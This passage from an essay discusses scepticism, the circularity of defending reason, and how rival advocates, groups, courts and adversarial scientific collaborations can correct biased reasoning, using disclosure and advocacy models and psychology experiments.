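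In his best-known reply, Sextus compared the sceptic to a man who climbs to a high place by a ladder and then kicks the ladder down, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sextus Empiricus*. The sceptic uses an argument to reach his position, and afterwards can do without it. Scholars disagree about how much Sextus was conceding. Sienkiewicz reports that Mark McPherran thinks the sceptic welcomes the self-refutation of his arguments, while Luca Castagnoli thinks the sceptic denies that they refute themselves.

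Whether a sceptic can throw away the ladder, meaning the arguments he used, depends on whether they led him to a state of mind or to a belief. Sextus wanted people to set equally convincing arguments against each other, stop taking sides and find peace of mind. Someone who has reached that state can keep it after forgetting how he got there, just as he can stay cheerful after forgetting the joke that cheered him up. But a critic who concludes that two thirds of people's political arguments are rationalisations holds a belief, and if he discards his evidence, he has nothing to support it.

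Sceptics can also reason from standards they don't share. Priest, in *The limits of thought in pre-Kantian philosophy*, says that Sextus directed many of his arguments against particular opponents. Karim could use the same method on Ruth, who says that profit belongs to whoever put up the money. Her sister lent her part of that money, so he might say that, by Ruth's own rule, the sister deserves a share. Karim doesn't have to believe the rule, because he only has to show that Ruth can't easily accept what follows from it.

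Machuca defends scepticism by arguing that his sceptic can use the argument from evolution without believing it. The sceptic borrows the scientific theories and rules of inference that other people accept and shows them where these seem to lead. Machuca quotes the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who thought a sceptic was within his rights in assuming science in order to refute it.

This answers the charge that the sceptic contradicts himself, but it also limits what he can show. Ruth could give up her rule, or say that it applies only to partners and not to lenders. Similarly, people who find that their standards lead to trouble know that something has to change, but not what. They may have misunderstood evolution or accepted a bad rule about justification, and they will have to reason further to decide which. Giving up their view of evolution or the rule is easier than giving up all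 reasoning.

### Defending reason by reasoning

Defenders of reason are also accused of reasoning in a circle. Machuca compares two arguments from evolution. Both start from the premise that natural selection shaped how people form beliefs and favours only survival and reproduction. The first adds the premise that false beliefs can be as useful as true ones, and its conclusion is that nobody is justified in thinking human faculties reliable. The second adds the premise that mostly true beliefs are more useful, and its conclusion is that people are justified in thinking their faculties reliable. The first argument undermines itself. Anyone making the second relies on those same faculties to learn about evolution and draw the conclusion, and so assumes in practice what the argument is meant to establish.

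Using reason to defend reason is epistemically circular, because it relies on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. This differs from the more obvious kind of circular argument, in which the conclusion is also one of the premises. Nagel argues that an evolutionary account of reason needs an independent basis for confidence in reason. Reid, despite his objections to Hume, agreed with him that reason can't defend itself.

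The philosopher William Alston thought some arguments of this kind were acceptable. Suppose Karim wants to know whether he can trust his eyes. He looks at a chair, writes down that it seems blue, looks again to check, and finds that it is blue. After a hundred chairs he has a perfect record. Alston argued that people are justified in believing what they seem to see unless they have reason to doubt it, even if they haven't first shown that sight is reliable. If so, every entry in Karim's record may be justified, and the record can support the conclusion that his eyes are reliable.

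But Karim would have had the same perfect record if his eyes made every green chair look blue. A test that a bad instrument passes as easily as a good one can't show which kind someone has. Alston acknowledged that the entries are justified only if sight really is reliable, and that the argument therefore offers "a stone instead of bread" to someone who wonders whether it is.

The philosopher Michael Bergmann holds that circular reasoning about a source of belief is a problem only for someone who already doubts that source. He imagines Becky, who has never doubted her senses but is curious about why she trusts them. She finds that her trust came from using them, and she goes on trusting them. Tom has heard a sceptical argument and seriously doubts his senses, so he can't use evidence from them to settle his doubt. Machuca replies that Becky might well start to doubt once she notices that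 her reasoning is circular. He adds that if she shouldn't, because scepticism is too implausible to take seriously, then Tom shouldn't have doubted either.

Machuca suspects that philosophers accept this circular reasoning mainly because they can't bear scepticism. Moon admits that he feels uncomfortable relying on his memory to believe that it is reliable, but he thinks living with scepticism would probably be a lot worse. That is an honest reason for accepting the circularity, but it isn't evidence that memory is reliable.

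When it comes to the profits, Ruth is more like Tom than like Becky. The bargaining experiments have given her a specific reason to doubt her judgement, so she can't restore her confidence by going over her case again, because she would probably find it convincing whether or not it was any good.

Machuca says that he suspends judgement about whether people are entitled to trust their faculties, and attributes this to his philosophical training or perhaps his "evolutionary hardwiring". He doesn't claim to have shown that reason must fail. It is hard to see how anyone could argue him out of his position, because he questions all human faculties at once, which leaves nothing else to appeal to. People who think that humans reason as advocates question only one use of one ability, so they can still appeal to things such as memory, measurement, arithmetic and the reasoning of people who want a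 different answer.

Reasoning also differs from Karim's eyes in his test because we can use it to design tests that it may fail. Psychologists worked out by reasoning that most people choose the wrong cards in Wason's puzzle, and many of those people can see their mistake when they hear the explanation. This won't satisfy someone who doubts the explanation too. But Ruth doesn't need to satisfy him before she adds up the timesheets, and she may not like the total.

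## Whether interested arguers can correct one another

If Ruth doesn't like the total, she can leave it out of her case. Karim will then read it to the staff, because the timesheets show that he worked most of the hours. The staff will hear the truth even though neither partner is trying to be impartial. Courts, parliaments and sciences all rely to some extent on this happening, and economists have worked out some of the conditions under which it should.

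### What silence gives away

Suppose Karim is selling the workshop's old van. An inspector has graded it on a scale of 1 to 5 and given him a certificate, which he can show to a buyer or withhold but can't forge. The buyer knows he has it and thinks all five grades are equally likely. A van is worth £1,000 for each point of its grade.

If Karim shows her nothing, she might offer £3,000, the average. But a seller with a 4 or a 5 would have shown her the certificate, so the grade must be 3 or less, and she should offer £2,000. At that price a seller with a 3 would have shown it too, so she should offer £1,500. But then a seller with a 2 would also have shown it. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it, so she should offer £1,000. She can therefore work out the grade whether or not Karim shows her the certificate.

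Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a listener who thinks strategically and knows enough about the subject and the speaker's interests may not need a second speaker. Competition between speakers isn't generally enough to make up for the lack of these advantages, but it can help if the speakers' interests differ enough.

If the buyer naively offers £3,000 whenever she sees no certificate, Karim will hide a 1 or a 2. But if a rival dealer also has a copy, the rival will show her any grade below 3, and Karim will show her any grade above 3. If neither shows her anything, the grade is 3 and her offer is right, without her having to think about anyone's motives.

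The example depends on assumptions that often fail. For one thing, the buyer knew that the certificate existed. If inspectors have never graded half of all vans, a silent seller may have nothing to show. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can then hide among the ungraded vans, and the average silent van is worth

(0.5 × £3,000 + 0.1 × £1,000 + 0.1 × £2,000) / 0.7 ≈ £2,570.

A seller with a 3 will still show his certificate, but one with a 1 will gladly take £2,570.

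Many listeners also fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. The senders predicted the receivers' behaviour fairly accurately and withheld information accordingly.

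A rival helps only if he has the evidence and wants the opposite result. If orders are falling, for example, neither Ruth nor Karim will want the bank to know. Nor can an inspector judge whether a theory of profit is right. Competition between the partners should show the staff the facts about money and hours, but it may do much less to settle which of those facts should count.

### Two advocates or one investigator

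Karim already had his certificate, but usually somebody has to look for evidence. In 1999 the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued that two advocates may look harder than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends their argument.

Suppose the accountant will divide the profits equally unless the old records favour one partner. One box of records may contain a document that helps Ruth, and another box one that helps Karim. A search of either box succeeds half the time, and if both succeed, the documents cancel out. The accountant hires a clerk to search. It is hard to write a contract that pays for good evidence, but easy to write one that depends on the decision, so the clerk gets a bonus if the split changes. (A bonus for an equal split would pay the clerk to do nothing.)

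A clerk who searches one box has a 50 per cent chance of the bonus. A clerk who searches both gets it only if exactly one search succeeds, and the chance of that is

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The second search is wasted effort, so the clerk searches only one box. Now suppose that Ruth searches one box and Karim the other, and each gains if the split moves in their favour. Ruth can gain only by searching, which gives her a 25 per cent chance of finding her document while Karim fails to find his. With enough money at stake, they will both search, and the accountant will see whatever was in the two boxes.

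The clerk's problem comes from the bonus, not from neutrality. A conscientious clerk paid an ordinary wage would search both boxes, so the argument matters most where nobody can count on, or check, an investigator's diligence.

Beniers and colleagues point out that if Ruth finds her document first, Karim can at best restore the equal split, so he will give up unless that is worth something to him. They suggest that advocates could take turns, as when a spending ministry argues for a bigger budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. This is cheaper but slower. Their model also makes the strong assumption that nobody, including Ruth, can conceal what they find.

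### The card task in groups

These models assume that listeners can recognise good evidence. Psychologists have tested this by giving groups the Wason selection task, the four-card puzzle. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to 143 American undergraduates. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9 per cent chose the right cards. The others worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75 per cent of the groups got it right. Some groups found the answer even though none of their members had found it alone.

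Later studies found smaller but still large improvements, such as from 9 to 50 per cent and from 20 to 63 per cent. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier reviewed similar gains on other problems among French and Japanese students, adults in a traditional Maya community and children as young as five.

A group might do well because its best argument wins, or because its most confident member tends to be right and gets their way. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate these explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). They gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball puzzle and two others like it. After answering each puzzle, a student read an earlier participant's argument, printed with no sign of how confident its author was. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds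 45 per cent of the time, and no student who had the right answer gave it up.

In a further experiment, the least confident people were no more likely to change their minds than the most confident. When people discussed such problems in groups, a member with the right answer nearly always persuaded the rest, even if someone else was more confident in a wrong one. Many of those persuaded could then solve new problems of the same kind alone, so they had apparently understood the argument rather than just given in.

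Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems where argument was most likely to matter, and they report less encouraging results from other researchers. In one study, pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong adopted the wrong answer. Another study found that people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they weren't sure of it.

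Nobody in these groups had much reason to want a wrong answer to win. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, had participants tackle the card task through auctions, where one person's gain could conflict with another's. These participants learned as much as people in ordinary discussion groups did. So people can learn from rivals, but the researchers attribute the learning partly to the payoffs, which showed bidders how well they were doing. People arguing about who deserves the profits don't get that kind of feedback.

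In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), Massolo and Traversi tested Argentine psychology students on abortion, a subject people care about, and on ordinary factual subjects. The students judged whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically. Among the 115 students given factual subjects, accuracy rose from 71 per cent alone to 78 per cent in groups. Among the 111 given arguments about abortion, it rose from 67 to 77 per cent, and was still 73 per cent when they worked alone again afterwards.

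Massolo and Traversi conclude that groups discussing factual subjects usually needed only one member with the right answer to reach it, while groups discussing abortion followed the majority. They suggest, calling the idea highly speculative, that members of the abortion groups were trying to persuade one another of their views on abortion rather than of the right answer.

The study's own figures make this doubtful. When only one member had started with the right answer, the group adopted it 27 per cent of the time on factual subjects and 41 per cent on abortion, the divisive topic, though there were few such cases. The groups discussing abortion also became better at spotting bad arguments for conclusions they liked and worse at spotting those for conclusions they disliked (down from 77 to 65 per cent). People defending their own side would have done the opposite. Perhaps the students were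 trying too hard to be fair. But 92 per cent of them supported abortion rights and most groups contained no opponent, so the study provides little evidence of what happens when the two sides meet.

### When everybody already agrees

In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, gathered about sixty people in Colorado into ten small groups, five from liberal Boulder and five from conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the Boulder residents had moved further left and the Colorado Springs residents further right, even in the opinions they gave anonymously, and members of each group disagreed less with one another.

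Psychologists call this group polarisation. Mercier attributes it to one-sided arguments piling up without anyone examining them. Another explanation is that people like to hold the admired opinion a little more strongly than their friends do, and shift their views when they learn where their friends stand. That would make polarisation a competition for status, although the anonymous answers suggest that people believed what they were saying.

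Some polarisation is reasonable. Suppose five people each have a separate piece of evidence that makes a claim 60 per cent likely. When they compare notes, the odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and each should be 88 per cent confident. But if all five got their evidence from the same newspaper, they still have only one piece and should stay at 60 per cent. People in like-minded groups often read the same things, and tend to forget this when they count how many friends agree with them.

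Ruth's evenings with her sister are like this, since almost everything her sister knows about the workshop came from Ruth.

### Arguing with people who have made up their minds

Polarised groups would matter less if their members changed their minds when they met an opponent. For some years many researchers feared that opposition would harden people's views instead, because a few experiments had shown that corrections could make people hold a false belief more strongly. This "backfire effect" now seems to be rare. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found little sign of it.

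Mercier thinks people often resist written arguments because no one is there to answer their objections. Someone reading a leaflet about the flu vaccine, for example, may think of an objection that the leaflet doesn't address. He cites research in which written messages in favour of the vaccine were largely ineffective, while discussion with experts significantly increased support for vaccination.

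In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this idea on a stubborn kind of belief. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and was still that much lower two months later. Most participants still believed the theory to some degree, but about a quarter ended up below the middle of the scale. A fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. In a follow-up in 2025, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence. Another follow-up found that the conversations worked about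 as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

This is good evidence that arguments can move even entrenched beliefs, but it doesn't show that they move them towards the truth. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues had a model argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Arguing for the theories raised belief about as much as arguing against them lowered it. When the model was told to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. So the truth had an advantage only once somebody had ruled out false claims, which the participants couldn't easily do for themselves during a conversation.

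### Thinking again, alone and in company

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers greatly overrate reflection, the habit of stopping to ask whether one's beliefs are well supported. One of his reasons is that people often don't know why they believe things. In a well-known experiment, shoppers strongly preferred whichever stockings lay at the right-hand end of the row, but explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship. His other reason is that when people do reconsider a belief, they usually conclude that they were right.

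*On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) replies to both. Against the first, the paper describes a detective who thinks the butler is guilty. If the detective asks himself why he thinks so, he may invent a respectable reason and never notice his prejudice against the butler's race. But he could instead go back over the evidence and discover that a businessman planted it. He doesn't need to know where his belief came from to correct it.

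That is possible, though the prejudice could also affect how he reads the evidence the second time. Ambardekar treats this worry as part of Kornblith's other argument and grants, for the sake of argument, that it applies to people who reflect alone. But the psychological evidence behind it is about individuals. Other people disagree with us far more often than we disagree with ourselves, and they are much better at finding the flaws in our arguments. So doubts about reflecting alone don't apply to reflecting with others.

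Ambardekar thinks that reflecting with others works best when several people take part, when they approach a problem differently, and when formal arrangements such as seminars and peer review subject their ideas to criticism. In one example, residents, police officers, engineers and accountants in New Haven, Connecticut, met to discuss muggings. The early suggestion was to park a police car on the corner, but they eventually settled on solar lamps for a bridge, which have apparently worked very well since 2010. We can't tell how often such meetings succeed from a single success picked out afterwards.

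Ambardekar also credits decades of public debate with turning the British Parliament against slavery, but admits that equally vigorous debate in the United States ended in civil war. The outcomes probably differed partly because far more of the people American abolitionists had to persuade lived off slave labour. Ambardekar reports that moderate differences of outlook seem to help discussion of such matters, while very deep ones can lead people to see their opponents as irrational or wicked.

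Ambardekar seems right to claim only that Kornblith's argument fails, not that people who reason together are generally reliable. Moshman likewise holds that groups can be less or more rational than their members, depending partly on their size and circumstances. The debaters who drew their sides by lot listened to an hour of opposing argument, and the gap between them hardly narrowed.

### Courts

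Lawyers can't win by changing sides either, so courts give the decision to someone else. The economist Gordon Tullock thought even this arrangement wasteful. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Common law versus civil law* (2008), he supposes that each side supplies 45 per cent of the resources in a typical American case and the government 10 per cent. Since one side is in the wrong, 45 per cent of the resources go toward reaching the wrong result. He preferred the inquisitorial system, in which the court leads the investigation and, on his assumptions, supplies 90 per cent of the resources.

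Tullock invented these percentages to illustrate the point. He also counts an advocate's effort as wasted from the standpoint of someone who knows which side was wrong. Nobody knows that before the trial, and if only one side had searched for evidence, the court would have less reason to trust that evidence.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares the two systems mathematically. In their model, an adversarial court compares the best evidence each side can find, while an ideal inquisitor averages a sample of the evidence. The parties know more about their own dispute, but the inquisitor is neutral. Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither system was better in general.

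Comparing each side's best evidence becomes unfair when one side can afford to search more widely. Suppose the workshop sues the hotel for damages, and experts' honest estimates are spread evenly between £0 and £100,000. If each side consults two experts and presents the more helpful estimate, the workshop's will average about £66,700 and the hotel's about £33,300. A court that splits the difference will award £50,000 on average, which is fair. But if the hotel consults twenty experts, its lowest estimate will average about £4,800, and the average award will fall to about £35,700. As with the letters Ruth picked out for the staff, the court could allow for this if it knew how many estimates each side had to choose from.

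The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", although he soon added that a lawyer could use it to make the truth look like falsehood. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model parties who can't lie but can withhold evidence. A defendant's lawyer picks questions that will make the plaintiff seem to be hiding something. These questions expose some plaintiffs who are withholding evidence, but they also discredit some who aren't withholding any.

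Fluet and Lanzi find that, for any given evidence, cross-examination alone doesn't change the court's chance of error, but shifts some of the mistakes from favouring the plaintiff to favouring the defendant. Because plaintiffs expect to win less often, they also put less work into gathering evidence, which makes the court's judgments worse. If the plaintiff's own lawyer can ask further questions afterwards, the court makes fewer mistakes on the same evidence than it would without cross-examination, although plaintiffs still have less reason to gather evidence. Fluet and Lanzi note that there is little empirical evidence on how cross-examination works in practice, so this remains a theory, but it shows why merely adding another interested party may not help.

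### Science and adversarial collaboration

Scientists also compete for discoveries, posts and prizes. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that this competition can be good for science because it stops everyone from doing the same thing. Suppose ten teams are working on a problem with two possible approaches. Everyone agrees that the first has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the second a 40 per cent chance, and that any four teams on the right approach will solve the problem. If every team takes the approach it thinks is more likely to be right, all ten choose the first, and there is a 60 per cent chance that they solve the problem.

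Now suppose that the teams mostly want a prize of £1 million, which the successful teams will share. With six teams on the first approach and four on the second, each can expect

0.6 × £1,000,000 / 6 = 0.4 × £1,000,000 / 4 = £100,000.

No team would gain by switching, and science is certain to solve the problem. The arrangement works only if the prize goes to teams that are right. If journals and universities reward striking results whether or not they are right, competition will produce striking results that may be wrong.

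Rival scientists can also criticise each other for years, each running experiments that suit their own side. In an adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, opponents design or analyse a study together, often with a third researcher as referee. Each side can object to a method before anyone knows which side the result will favour.

Kahneman took part in an adversarial collaboration about money and happiness. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Killingsworth and Kahneman then re-examined Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. *Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved* (2023) reported that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people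 and kept rising for everyone else. Kahneman and Deaton's questions had been too crude to tell fairly happy people from very happy ones, and Killingsworth had missed the levelling off by looking at averages. Both men had been partly right, and each had a rival who was motivated to find his mistakes.

Some such projects leave the dispute unresolved. In 2025 a large consortium published a test of two leading theories of consciousness, using brain recordings from 256 people. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions beforehand. The results contradicted important predictions of each theory, but both kept their supporters. The collaboration still gave other scientists results that neither side could easily dismiss as its opponents' work, which may be more useful than getting either side to change its mind.

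### Who watches the referees

Judges, editors and referees have interests too. A scientist who reviews a paper may be the author's rival or hope for a favour in return, and a judge may want promotion. This raises the question of whether an institution can correct its members' biases if even the people at the top are biased.

But the naive buyer learned her van's grade from two dealers, neither of whom was impartial. She only needed someone who would gain by telling her whatever Karim wanted to hide. Institutions can often arrange this, for example by letting the losing side appeal or publishing data so that rivals can look for mistakes.

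Groups of arguers have more trouble correcting for interests that all their members share. Lawyers on opposite sides may both profit from a long case. Psychologists who disagree with one another may all want the public to think that psychology makes remarkable discoveries. Rivals won't expose an error that suits all of them, so outsiders need access to the evidence and some reason to use it.

Mercier says that dialogue also requires participants to share some incentives, even if it is just that they will all be better off with accurate beliefs. Ruth and Karim share a stronger incentive, because they will both be poorer if their quarrel closes the workshop. So they might agree on an accountant whom neither would have picked alone, and each check the accountant's figures for mistakes that help the other. Together they should catch most of those mistakes, though neither will look very hard for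 ones that cost only the tax office.
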